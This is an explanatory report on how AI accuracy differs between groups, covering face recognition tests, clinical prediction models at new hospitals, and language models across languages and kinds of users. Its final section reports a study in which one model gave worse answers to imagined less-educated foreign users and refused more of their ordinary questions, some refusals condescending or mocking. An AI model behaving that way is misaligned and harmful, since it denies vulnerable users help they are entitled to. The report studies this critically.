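Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist, a database of people the police are looking for. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) tested NEC software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Volunteers wearing numbered badges walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times in the summer of 2022. The testing laboratory later replayed the video against a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs. This watchlist was much larger than any real one at the time, in order to produce enough errors to study.

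At its default threshold of 0.6, NEC's software recognised volunteers on 89% of passes when they were on the watchlist. When they were not, it raised a false alert on 0.3% of passes, which Mansfield scales down to about 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000. Seven volunteers had false alerts, four of them Asian and three Black. At a threshold of 0.56, 33 volunteers had false alerts: 22 Black, 8 Asian and 3 White, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the passes. In a separate test that used still photographs and no threshold, the software ranked the right person first every time.

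The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same street video. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software also recognised 89% of passes, and it raised seven false alerts, all involving the same three people. At 50, the software raised 21 false alerts involving ten people, and the false alert rates were 1.7% for Black volunteers, 0.2% for Asian volunteers and zero for White volunteers.

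The laboratory calls Corsight's software "equitable" at 55 because the differences between groups are not statistically significant. This is a weak criterion, since testing fewer volunteers would make it even easier to meet. The laboratory acknowledges that three people are too few to reveal a difference. A better argument is that false alerts would be rare for everybody with a realistic watchlist. UK police guidance suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000. The rate for Black women at 55 was 0.83%, or about 0.08% when scaled to a watchlist of 18,000, which is just under that limit. But the standard error is as large as the rate, so the true rate could well be over the limit.

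Results from one product don't carry over to another. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that Essex Police had used a figure from the NEC test to justify a threshold of 0.6 for its Corsight system, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

In street tests, the surroundings can also create apparent differences between groups. On the most crowded day, NEC's software recognised 77% of passes by volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% of those by taller ones, probably because other people hid the shorter volunteers from the camera. Most of the youngest volunteers were cadets who came that day, so Mansfield attributes the lower recognition rate for people under 21 (84%, against 90% for older volunteers) partly to height and crowding. In the Corsight analysis, more Black volunteers attended on the day with the best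 recognition rate, which raised their average.

### Larger databases and human checkers

These tests are well controlled. The same staff photographed every volunteer with the same devices, and the groups in the reference database were the same size. A difference in false positives between groups therefore reflects the software and the faces much more than the cameras or the database. But a police force wants to know what will happen with its own pictures, database and staff.

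The Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. That is about 90 times as many as in the Cognitec test. If false matches were independent and the mix of people stayed the same, the overall FPIR of 0.2% at 0.85 would rise to about 17%. The increase would be smaller if a few easily confused people accounted for most of the errors. The test produced no false positives at 0.9, but a search of a database that size still could. Because false matches tend to be with people from the same group, the rate for Black women depends heavily on how many Black women are in the real database.

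The tests also leave out the officers who check the results. POST says that an operator verifies matches before passing them to investigators. This check matters most when police set no threshold and ask for a fixed number of the closest faces, such as 50. Every search for someone who is not in the database then returns 50 wrong people, so the FPIR is 100% for every group and the gaps between groups in the tables disappear. Grother and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends on the human reviewers. They cite evidence that reviewers' ability is often poor, varies widely, and depends on the reviewer's race and sex in combination with those of the people in the photographs. If officers are worse at telling members of one group apart, that group could suffer more wrong identifications even when the software's error rates are the same for all groups.

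### Whether poor pictures widen the gaps

The volunteers' pictures were much better than many that police search with. The faces measured about 200 pixels between the eyes, and staff usually retook a photograph if it was blurred or the subject had blinked. They took all of a volunteer's pictures within a day or two, so the tests did not measure how recognition deteriorates as people age. Mansfield accepts that worse pictures may give worse results. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, give the example of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested in 2020 after a false match, which the police later blamed on a poor surveillance image. They also note that none of the laboratory's volunteers was under 12.

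NIST's work gives some reason to expect different effects on the two errors. False positives occur even with perfect pictures, because some people's faces are too similar for the software to distinguish. False negatives depend strongly on photography, and NIST lists ways bad photography can affect one group more than another. For example, poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera that staff don't adjust for height will photograph very tall or short people at an angle.

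Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested this with artificial faces. They generated 50,000 faces, used a second program to label them by race and sex, and drew samples meant to mirror the US population. In each run, they searched a database of 167 faces for 167 probe faces, about half of which were not in it. They degraded the probe images in steps, changing contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle or resolution one at a time, and repeated the procedure 256 times. They used ArcFace, an open-source recognition model, with a fixed threshold.

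False positives were most common when pictures were close to their original quality. They mostly became rarer as quality fell, although low contrast or excessive brightness could produce many. False negatives became more common as quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. The highest false negative rate was about 20 times the highest false positive rate. Degrading a picture probably makes the face look less like everyone in the database, including the person it belongs to, so fewer pairs reach the threshold, whether or not they show the same person.

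As image quality fell, the gaps between groups shrank for false positives and grew for misses. Black people, and Black women in particular, tended to have the most false positives, and White men often had the fewest. Asian and Black women generally had the most misses. Cuellar and colleagues write in their discussion that both error rates rise with degradation, but in their own curves the false positive rate mostly falls.

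The experiment differed greatly from a police search. It used one algorithm and a database with only 20 to 30 Black faces, and it relied on software to assign race. The system also had to process pictures in which it could not detect a face, which an operational system might reject. Still, tests on real photographs give some support to the finding on misses. NIST also found more misses among people born in Africa and the Caribbean when it used the lower-quality border-crossing pictures.

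The finding on false positives is less secure, because it depends on the fixed threshold. If blurred pictures make the software miss too many suspects, an operator may lower the threshold to find them, which would also let through more false matches. The gap in false positives could then widen again, as it does at the lower thresholds in the Corsight test. Cuellar and colleagues did not vary the threshold, so their experiment can't show how large the gap would be.

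## Clinical models tested on new patients

Hospitals use clinical models to read scans, warn of illness early and pick out patients who need extra care. Developers build these models from patient records, many of which come from a few places. *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz, 2020) examined US studies from 2015 to 2019 that trained deep-learning models for diagnostic tasks. In 56 of the studies, the home state of at least one group of patients could be identified. California supplied patients to 22 studies, Massachusetts to 15 and New York to 14, while 34 states supplied none. About a fifth of Americans live in those three states, but about 60% of the studies used patients only from there, according to Stanford HAI, the university institute that published the brief.

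Much of the research on AI in intensive care uses data from a single hospital. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, a 2025 review, counted 1,215 studies that developed a model, and 46% of them used versions of MIMIC, a public set of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Only 24% of all the studies in the review included an external validation, which tests a finished model on data from a place or population whose data were not used to build it.

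A model trained on a narrow dataset won't necessarily fail elsewhere, and Kaushal and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Some developers also test much more widely. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* used brain scans from 204 cities in 44 states and reports that the tool generalised well.

Few clinical studies of AI take place in poor countries. *Disparities in clinical studies of AI enabled applications from a global perspective* (Yang, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 159 studies that used AI in patients' care. About 74% took place in high-income countries, 24% in upper-middle-income countries and under 2% in lower-middle-income countries. One study, in Mozambique, took place in a low-income country. Of the studies that reported patients' sex, 47% had a moderate or large imbalance between the sexes. Some of that imbalance is appropriate,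 since a study of sleep apnoea should include more men if more men have it.

Often nobody can work out the error rates for different groups afterwards, because the studies don't describe their patients. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a 2025 review of 390 clinical AI studies, found that 84% of all the studies and 44% of the US ones gave no breakdown by ethnicity.

### Familiar and unfamiliar patients

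*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) looked at whether models perform worse on unfamiliar patients. It compared the accuracy of models and clinicians on the same cases, using 171 studies that covered 209,772 patients. All the models had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use.

| Patients | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | p-value |
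|---|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as the model's development | 82.9% | 77.3% | below 0.001 |
| Different country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |
| White and Asian | 82.0% | 78.1% | below 0.001 |
| Black and multiracial | 79.7% | 79.2% | 0.93 |
| High- and upper-middle-income countries | 81.6% | 77.5% | below 0.001 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | 0.48 |

The models were almost 9 points less accurate on unfamiliar patients, while clinicians were only 1 point less accurate, so harder cases probably don't explain the models' drop. But the two rows come from different studies of different models and diseases. The racial comparison is even rougher, because Chen and colleagues inferred race from the country when a study did not report it.

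They describe the results for underrepresented patients as "performance parity", because the models did not do significantly worse than clinicians. As in the Corsight test, there is too little data for the lack of a significant difference to mean much. Only about eight groups of patients came from lower-middle-income countries, where the models were 5.5 points less accurate than the clinicians. The clinicians in those studies were also more accurate than clinicians in richer countries. This is some evidence against the idea that AI is replacing poor human diagnosis, although hospitals that can run such a study are unlikely to be short of specialists.

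### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation in which the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations (*From Algorithm to Bedside*, 2026). Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, was 0.63. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

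*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) suggests several reasons for the poor result. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to be much help.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. The second version did better at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

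| Health system | Visits by Black patients | AUROC | Threshold | False alarms among visits without sepsis | Flagged visits that were sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 15% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 5% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 66% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 43% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

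These results go against the hypothesis that accuracy is lowest for disadvantaged patients. The model did best at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured people, and worst at a prestigious university hospital whose patients are mostly White. Wong and colleagues attribute this mainly to the kind of sepsis. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department, whereas university hospitals see more sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay, which is harder to predict. Short visits by people who are not very ill also raise the AUROC because they give the model many easy cases. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no large differences beyond those associated with a group's rate of sepsis.

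The right threshold varied far more than the AUROC, so Michigan and Emory could not simply have used each other's.

Wong and colleagues also followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a result from a common blood test, because the model is unreliable in that hour without it. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model gives no usable warning for any of them, it catches 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of all cases. At Emory, where 10% of cases were excluded, the same calculation gives 54%.

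### Kidney models trained mostly on men

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often develops in hospital. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a model to predict it from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*, a 2026 review, reports that the model predicted 55.8% of episodes up to 48 hours before clinicians recognised them, with an AUROC of 0.92. However, 93.6% of the patients were men, and models trained on these data did worse for women.

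Women made up 6.4% of the 703,782 people, or about 45,000, which is plenty to measure an error rate and would be a large training set by itself. The problem was their small weight in the average, where a given improvement for men counts nearly fifteen times as much as the same improvement for women.

Jie Cao and colleagues later rebuilt parts of the model to test it on a more balanced population, as the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes. They found that it performed worse for women than for men among both veterans and Michigan's own patients. Updating it with Michigan data, which included more women, removed most of the gap at Michigan, but the gap persisted among veterans. This suggests that female veterans differ from other female patients in ways the records don't capture well.

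Other kidney models have given mixed results at new hospitals. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, tested one across six US health systems and concluded that it would probably lose accuracy at a new site, because risk factors differed between populations. The same laboratory result can then imply a different risk at a different hospital, which reweighting old test results can't reveal. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and External Validation of a Machine Learning Risk Score*, tested a model developed at one centre on about 500,000 admissions at six hospitals. It separated high-risk from low-risk patients about as well elsewhere as it did at the centre where it was developed.

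### Missed disease on chest X-rays

If software that sorts chest X-rays by urgency labels a sick patient healthy, that patient may wait longest for a radiologist. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on large public collections of X-rays and counted how often the classifiers output "no finding" for patients who had disease. This happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes.

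The classifiers made these errors on patients from the same collections that supplied their training data, so using them at a new hospital can't be the cause. Women were not a small minority in those collections either.

Classifiers can make more errors when they move to a new hospital. In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022) tested four chest X-ray classifiers, including a third-party product, on 410 images from a community health system in Ontario. Sensitivity, the share of abnormal images that a classifier flags, was 20.7 percentage points below the developers' figures (95% interval 13.5 to 29.1). The share of normal images correctly passed was 10.5 points lower. For images with critical findings, such as those needing urgent treatment, sensitivity was 43.4 points lower. But the researchers deliberately added difficult cases, so the results for the whole set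 are worse than the hospital would ordinarily see.

Such drops occur partly because classifiers learn shortcuts. X-rays often have letters or marks in the corners, and if a hospital uses a certain mark mostly for very sick patients, a classifier can score well by detecting the mark. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) identified a component in a common type of image model that concentrated on the corners instead of the lungs in 79% of 200 X-rays from one public collection. Models of two other designs had similar components. Attention to a corner doesn't prove that the diagnosis depends on it, but a model that relies on such marks may miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use them.

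### When the best model at one hospital is worse at the next

Hospitals usually pick the model with the best test results. In many benchmarks this is sensible, because models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this tendency can hold on average even when it fails for most of the new cases.

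Researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to say whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on the old and new data had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used a method called OODSelect (for "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data) to search the new images for a subset on which this relationship reverses. OODSelect gives every image a weight between 0 and 1 and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correlation as low as possible, while keeping their sum close to a chosen number of images. It found 55,000 images, 77% of the new data, on which the correlation was −0.60.

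It may seem impossible for the better model to be worse on 77% of the images and still better overall. Here is an example with two models:

| Model | Accuracy at first hospital | Selected 77% of new images | Other 23% | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 78% | 95% | 81.9% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 70% | 77.7% |

Model A scores higher overall because of its large lead on the smaller part. A hospital that looks only at the last column will choose A, although B is right more often for most of its patients.

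Because searching so many images could turn up a pattern by chance, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images using one set of models and measured the correlation with another. The correlation also reversed, though less strongly, when the two sets of models had different designs. It stayed positive in random subsets of images and was close to zero in the images that models most often got wrong, so the method was not simply selecting hard images. The size of the subset varied by dataset, and in a benchmark of drawings and photographs, OODSelect found a reversed correlation for only about 6% of the new images.

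*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, MIT EECS's own account of the work, says that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. This overstates the evidence. A correlation of −0.60 is a tendency with many exceptions, and it doesn't measure the size of the loss, which is only 2 points in the example above.

The selected patients are also hard to distinguish from the rest. They differed somewhat in sex and race, and 68% of them were labelled with a less common type of condition of the lung's lining, compared with 61% of the full set. These differences are too small for a hospital to use in deciding which model should read which patient's X-ray. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversal to shortcuts, but different labelling habits could also produce it. If two hospitals label borderline images differently,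 the models that best learned the first hospital's habits will match the second hospital's labels least.

### Tuberculosis screening and local thresholds

Tuberculosis is most common in countries that have few radiologists, so software that reads chest X-rays is particularly useful there. The software gives each X-ray a score. People whose X-rays score above a threshold then have their sputum tested in a laboratory, which is more reliable but costs much more than the X-ray reading.

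*Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting* (Qin et al., 2021) compared five commercial AI products at screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All of the nearly 24,000 people screened had a laboratory test for tuberculosis, whatever their X-ray looked like, so the study could count the cases that the X-ray missed. All five products did better than the local radiologists, but their performance was worse among older people and people who had had tuberculosis before.

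Previous tuberculosis makes false alarms more likely because it leaves scars on the lungs that can look like active infection. Older people have more of these scars and more lung disease of other kinds. Suppose that at some threshold the software wrongly flags 20% of healthy people who have never had tuberculosis and 50% of healthy people who have. In a district where 5% of the healthy people screened have had it, 21.5% of them will need an unnecessary laboratory test, compared with 29% in a district where 30% have had it. People with scars are also among the most important to screen, because tuberculosis often comes back.

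The World Health Organization has recommended such software since 2021 as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over, and it advises programmes to set the threshold locally. One reason is that populations differ in age and past disease. Another is that each product has its own scale of scores, which an update can change. A threshold taken from a manufacturer's manual or a foreign study may therefore give quite different results in a new place.

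Even if accuracy were identical everywhere, the best threshold would depend on how common tuberculosis is. Suppose a low threshold catches 95% of cases and flags 30% of people without the disease, while a high one catches 85% and flags 15%. The table shows the results of both thresholds for 10,000 people.

| Setting | Threshold | Cases found | Laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community, 1% have tuberculosis | Low | 95 of 100 | 3,065 |
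| Community, 1% have tuberculosis | High | 85 of 100 | 1,570 |
| Clinic, 15% have tuberculosis | Low | 1,425 of 1,500 | 3,975 |
| Clinic, 15% have tuberculosis | High | 1,275 of 1,500 | 2,550 |

Lowering the threshold requires about 150 laboratory tests for each additional case found in the community, but fewer than 10 in the clinic. A programme with few test kits could reasonably choose the high threshold in the community and the low one in the clinic.

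To set a threshold locally, a programme runs the software on a sample of its own patients, gives them all the laboratory test, and works out how many cases it would find and how many tests it would need at each threshold. The sample needs enough people with tuberculosis, which is hard to achieve where the disease is rare. If 1% of people have it, finding 100 cases takes a sample of about 10,000. A single local threshold also does not remove the difference between people with and without scars. A programme could set separate thresholds for the two groups, much as *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (2025) does for hospital inpatients and outpatients, but it would need an even larger sample.

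### Missing patients and wrong labels

Training on more varied data can fix some of these failures. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested three models on photographs of skin conditions across a range of skin tones, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The models did much worse than in their original tests, and worse on dark skin than on light skin. Further training on the varied photographs closed the gap between skin tones.

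The same researchers found that dermatologists who judged from photographs alone also did worse on dark skin. Developers often use dermatologists' opinions as the correct answers. If a developer collects thousands more pictures of dark skin and has dermatologists label them from the photographs alone, the model will learn the dermatologists' mistakes, and a test with the same labels will count those mistakes as correct.

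The sepsis evaluation has a similar weakness. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a laboratory culture and given antibiotics, so they could not count patients whose sepsis staff had missed altogether. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, and staff treat 80 and overlook 20. The model flags 48 of the 80 and 4 of the 20. Its measured detection rate would be 60%, but its true rate would be 52%, and the evaluation would count the 4 correct alerts as false alarms. Testing ten times as many patients would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate. If staff overlook sepsis more often in one group, the estimate for that group will be less accurate.

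Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) describe the best-known case of a wrong label in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. US health systems used a commercial model to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost, which assumed that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

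The data included Black patients, and the model predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. It would have passed an evaluation that compared predicted with actual costs, however many patients of each race the evaluation included. Obermeyer and colleagues instead compared the model's scores with patients' illnesses. When they retrained the model to predict a measure of health, many more Black patients qualified for extra help.

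## Language models tested across languages and kinds of users

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, replies in whatever language its user writes, so one product serves speakers of many languages. Most tests of these models are in English. To measure accuracy in another language, testers either translate an English test or collect questions that people wrote in that language, and each method introduces its own errors.

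### Translated tests

Testers often translate MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. Every language gets the same questions, but translation errors can make a model score lower in Swahili, for example, than in English. Suppose a model answers 90% of four-option questions correctly in English, and the translator garbles 5% of the questions so badly that the model can only guess. Its score falls to 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 25%, or about 86.8%, even if it handles the language as well as English. Machine translation tends to be worst for low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing models, so this error is probably largest there.

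Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce it in *Global MMLU*. Their version covers English and 41 other languages. Professionals worked on the translations for 14 of those languages, a wider group of contributors worked on 11, and the remaining 16 rely on machine translation.

A question about US law is still about US law after it is translated, however good the translation. To find out how common such questions are, Singh and colleagues asked 200 people to review 2,850 of the English originals, with at least three people reading each one. The reviewers judged that 28% of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The share was 68% in the humanities but only about 3% in science and mathematics. Of the questions about a region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Of those about a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, 4% South Asian culture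 and 1.1% African culture.

A high score on a test translated into Yoruba, a Nigerian language, may mean that the model is good at answering questions about American history in Yoruba, even if it answers questions about Nigerian law poorly. A model can learn American facts from English text and use them in other languages, but English text contains much less about local matters elsewhere. A translated test may therefore overstate how well the model answers the questions Yoruba speakers actually have. Bad translations lower the score, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which error is larger.

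Singh and colleagues also found that the choice of questions affects how models rank. They ranked 14 models on the whole reviewed sample, then on the culture-dependent questions and on the rest. On average across languages, the culture-dependent questions produced 5.7 changes of rank and the others 3.4. Some of that difference arises because the other questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them has to resemble the overall ranking. There are also only about 800 culture-dependent questions, so chance can affect their ranking more.

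### Questions from local exams

Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *INCLUDE*, collected questions from local exams instead of translating them. The set has 197,243 questions from 1,926 exams in 52 countries and 44 languages, including university entrance papers, medical and legal licensing exams, and driving tests. About 40% of the questions came from existing tests, most of which covered a single language, and native speakers checked the rest against the original documents. About a third of the questions, in subjects such as mathematics and physics, have the same answer everywhere. Another 19% depend on local laws, rules or procedures, and 16% on culture or history. The remaining 30% may depend on the region in less obvious ways, as questions about business practice do.

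The drawback is that each language now has different questions. If a model gets 85% in Greek and 70% in Nepali, it may be worse at Nepali, or the Nepali exams may be harder. Human results on the same exams would help separate the two explanations. Chance can also produce gaps between languages, because the version of INCLUDE that Romanou and colleagues used for their main results has at most 550 questions per language. At about 77% accuracy, two languages have to differ by about 5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

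Some tests change the language and the topic together. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes BLEnD, a test of knowledge about everyday life in different cultures. Models did well on questions about the United States and worse on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. These results may be close to what an Ethiopian user experiences, but they don't show a developer whether the model needs more Amharic or more facts about Ethiopia. Testing the questions about Ethiopia in English as well would separate the two.

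Few people use chatbots to answer exam questions, so neither kind of test matches the requests that models receive. An opinion piece from the Global Center on AI Governance reports that African-language tools perform worse in real conditions than their benchmark scores suggest, but it gives no figures.

### How large the gaps are now

The strongest models score nearly as well on translated exam questions as on the English versions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes scores in 14 languages as a percentage of each model's own English score. The table's newer figures come from Anthropic's *Multilingual support* as it stood in November 2026, and those for Opus 4 and Haiku 3.5 come from the October 2025 version. Haiku is the company's line of small, cheap models.

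| Language | Opus 4 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 94.6% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 96.7% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 80.1% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 72.9% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 64.7% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 96.3% | 98.5% | 46.1% | 87.0% |

The shortfall in Yoruba shrank from 21% with Opus 4 to under 4% with Opus 5.5. The comparison is approximate because the older scores come from a different translation of MMLU. Progress on this test may not carry over to local questions. Singh and colleagues warn that developers who tune their models to translated versions of MMLU risk fitting them to its cultural biases.

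These ratios make the remaining gaps look smaller than they seem to users, because users notice errors. Anthropic does not give the English scores alongside the ratios, but if Haiku 5.5 scored 90% in English, it would score 87.0% of that, or 78.3%, in Yoruba. Its error rate would more than double, from 10% to 21.7%. With the same English score, Fable 5.2 would have an error rate of 11.4% in Yoruba. A company that picks a small model to save money may therefore also get a much larger gap between languages.

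Scores on local exam questions have also risen. GPT-4o, which Romanou and colleagues tested as a leading multilingual model in 2024, got about 77% on INCLUDE. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* thread lists results for Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June 2026: 90.5% on INCLUDE, 92.9% on MILU, which uses exam questions in Indian languages, and 93.2% on Global-MMLU. A model can have a high average and still do badly in one language. If the Global-MMLU figure averages all 42 languages, a model could reach it with 94% in 41 of them and 60% in the last.

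Not long ago, language models commonly scored much lower in some languages than in English. The research notes *Multilingual prompt engineering challenges* (2026) record a 2025 test in which Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model, scored 70.3% in English and 40.1% in Swahili. The notes also give average scores from another 2025 test, on educational tasks: 70.9% for English, 63.1% for Hindi and 49.7% for Telugu. About 80 million people speak Telugu as their first language, but it makes up 0.02% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that developers use to train models.

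### Languages without a published score

Anthropic's table covers 14 of the 41 languages other than English in Global-MMLU. The 27 it leaves out include Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Somali, Nepali, Sinhala and Telugu, as well as Russian and Turkish. Anthropic says Claude is capable in many more languages than the table lists and advises customers to test the ones they need, but a small clinic or charity working in Somali is unlikely to have a test set.

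Global-MMLU leaves out Urdu, Marathi, Tamil, Burmese, Oromo and Zulu, each of which has more than ten million native speakers. Other tests cover some of the languages it omits. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) describes AfroBench, which combines 22 datasets to test 64 African languages on 15 tasks. AfroBench showed a clear gap in performance, which Shikwambane attributes to uneven amounts of digital text. But most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages appear in none of these tests.

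Models probably work less well in the languages missing from Anthropic's table than in the listed ones, since a language without tests usually lacks training text too. The missing languages could score lower than Yoruba, which has the lowest score in the table.

Developers have begun to report differences in performance across languages more regularly. In early 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card*, published with the model, included tests of the gap between English and several low-resource languages for the first time. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on Global-MMLU and MILU and states that "Output quality varies by language."

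### The same question from a different user

Two people who ask the same question in English may also get different answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this by putting a short biography of an imaginary user before each multiple-choice question. The imaginary users differed in education, English fluency and country of origin. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The table shows the share of 1,000 SciQ questions that each model answered correctly in one experiment.

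| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user but by less than one point for the more educated one. Neither nationality nor lack of education alone had nearly as much effect. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama's accuracy fell by 21 points even for the educated American user, so much of its drop probably came from putting any biography before the question.

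The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers wrote the biography. With another set of biographies for less educated users, Claude scored about 80% for Iranians, 83% to 85% for Chinese users and 92% for Americans. GPT-4's score fell by 2 to 3 points for all three groups.

Refusals explain part of Claude's drop, because refused questions did not count as correct. Averaged over both sets of questions, Claude refused 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users, 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.6% when there was no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged that 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking.

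They suggest that the cause is biased training data, or human raters who reward answers that confirm their own beliefs. Another possible explanation is that Claude may have treated the biography as a role to play, since it answered a few questions in broken English or rural slang and mentioned life in "my village". That would still fail a real user, but a developer would fix it differently from biased data or ratings.

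Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the work at a conference in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. They acknowledge that their biographies may be caricatures and that people rarely introduce themselves this way. Chatbots that remember details from earlier conversations could more often have this kind of information about their users.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), a newer experiment, varied how well the user writes. It started from real requests for writing help that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese. A language model translated each request into English several times, at different levels of writing skill. The researchers specified a level from 1 to 4 separately for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). Then 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered the same 5,000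 versions, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

Each one-step improvement in a single feature of the request raised the grade by 0.04 to 0.14 points. Moving three steps, from the bottom of the scale to the top, would therefore raise it by 0.12 to 0.42 points. The upper figure is twice the gain from using a model ten times as large, which scored about 0.21 points higher. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but weak organisation and vocabulary in a request tended to produce the same weaknesses in the answer. This matters for people who ask for help with a job application because their English is weak.

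It is less clear how much of this is a penalty for poor English. Content was one of the two features with the largest effect, and at the lowest content level the translating model had instructions to make the ideas vague. The grader, however, saw an accurate translation of the original request, so an answer could lose marks because the request given to the model lacked information. The same would happen to a native speaker who wrote vaguely. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still went with better answers, but better grammar went with worse ones. The experiment also used no text by real learners of English, and the automatic grades correlated only moderately with human grades (0.55).

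The two experiments support the claim that some models perform worse for less fluent users, though the 26-point drop is an extreme result from one older model. Neither experiment covers today's leading closed models, and GPT-4's results held steady, so the effect isn't inevitable.

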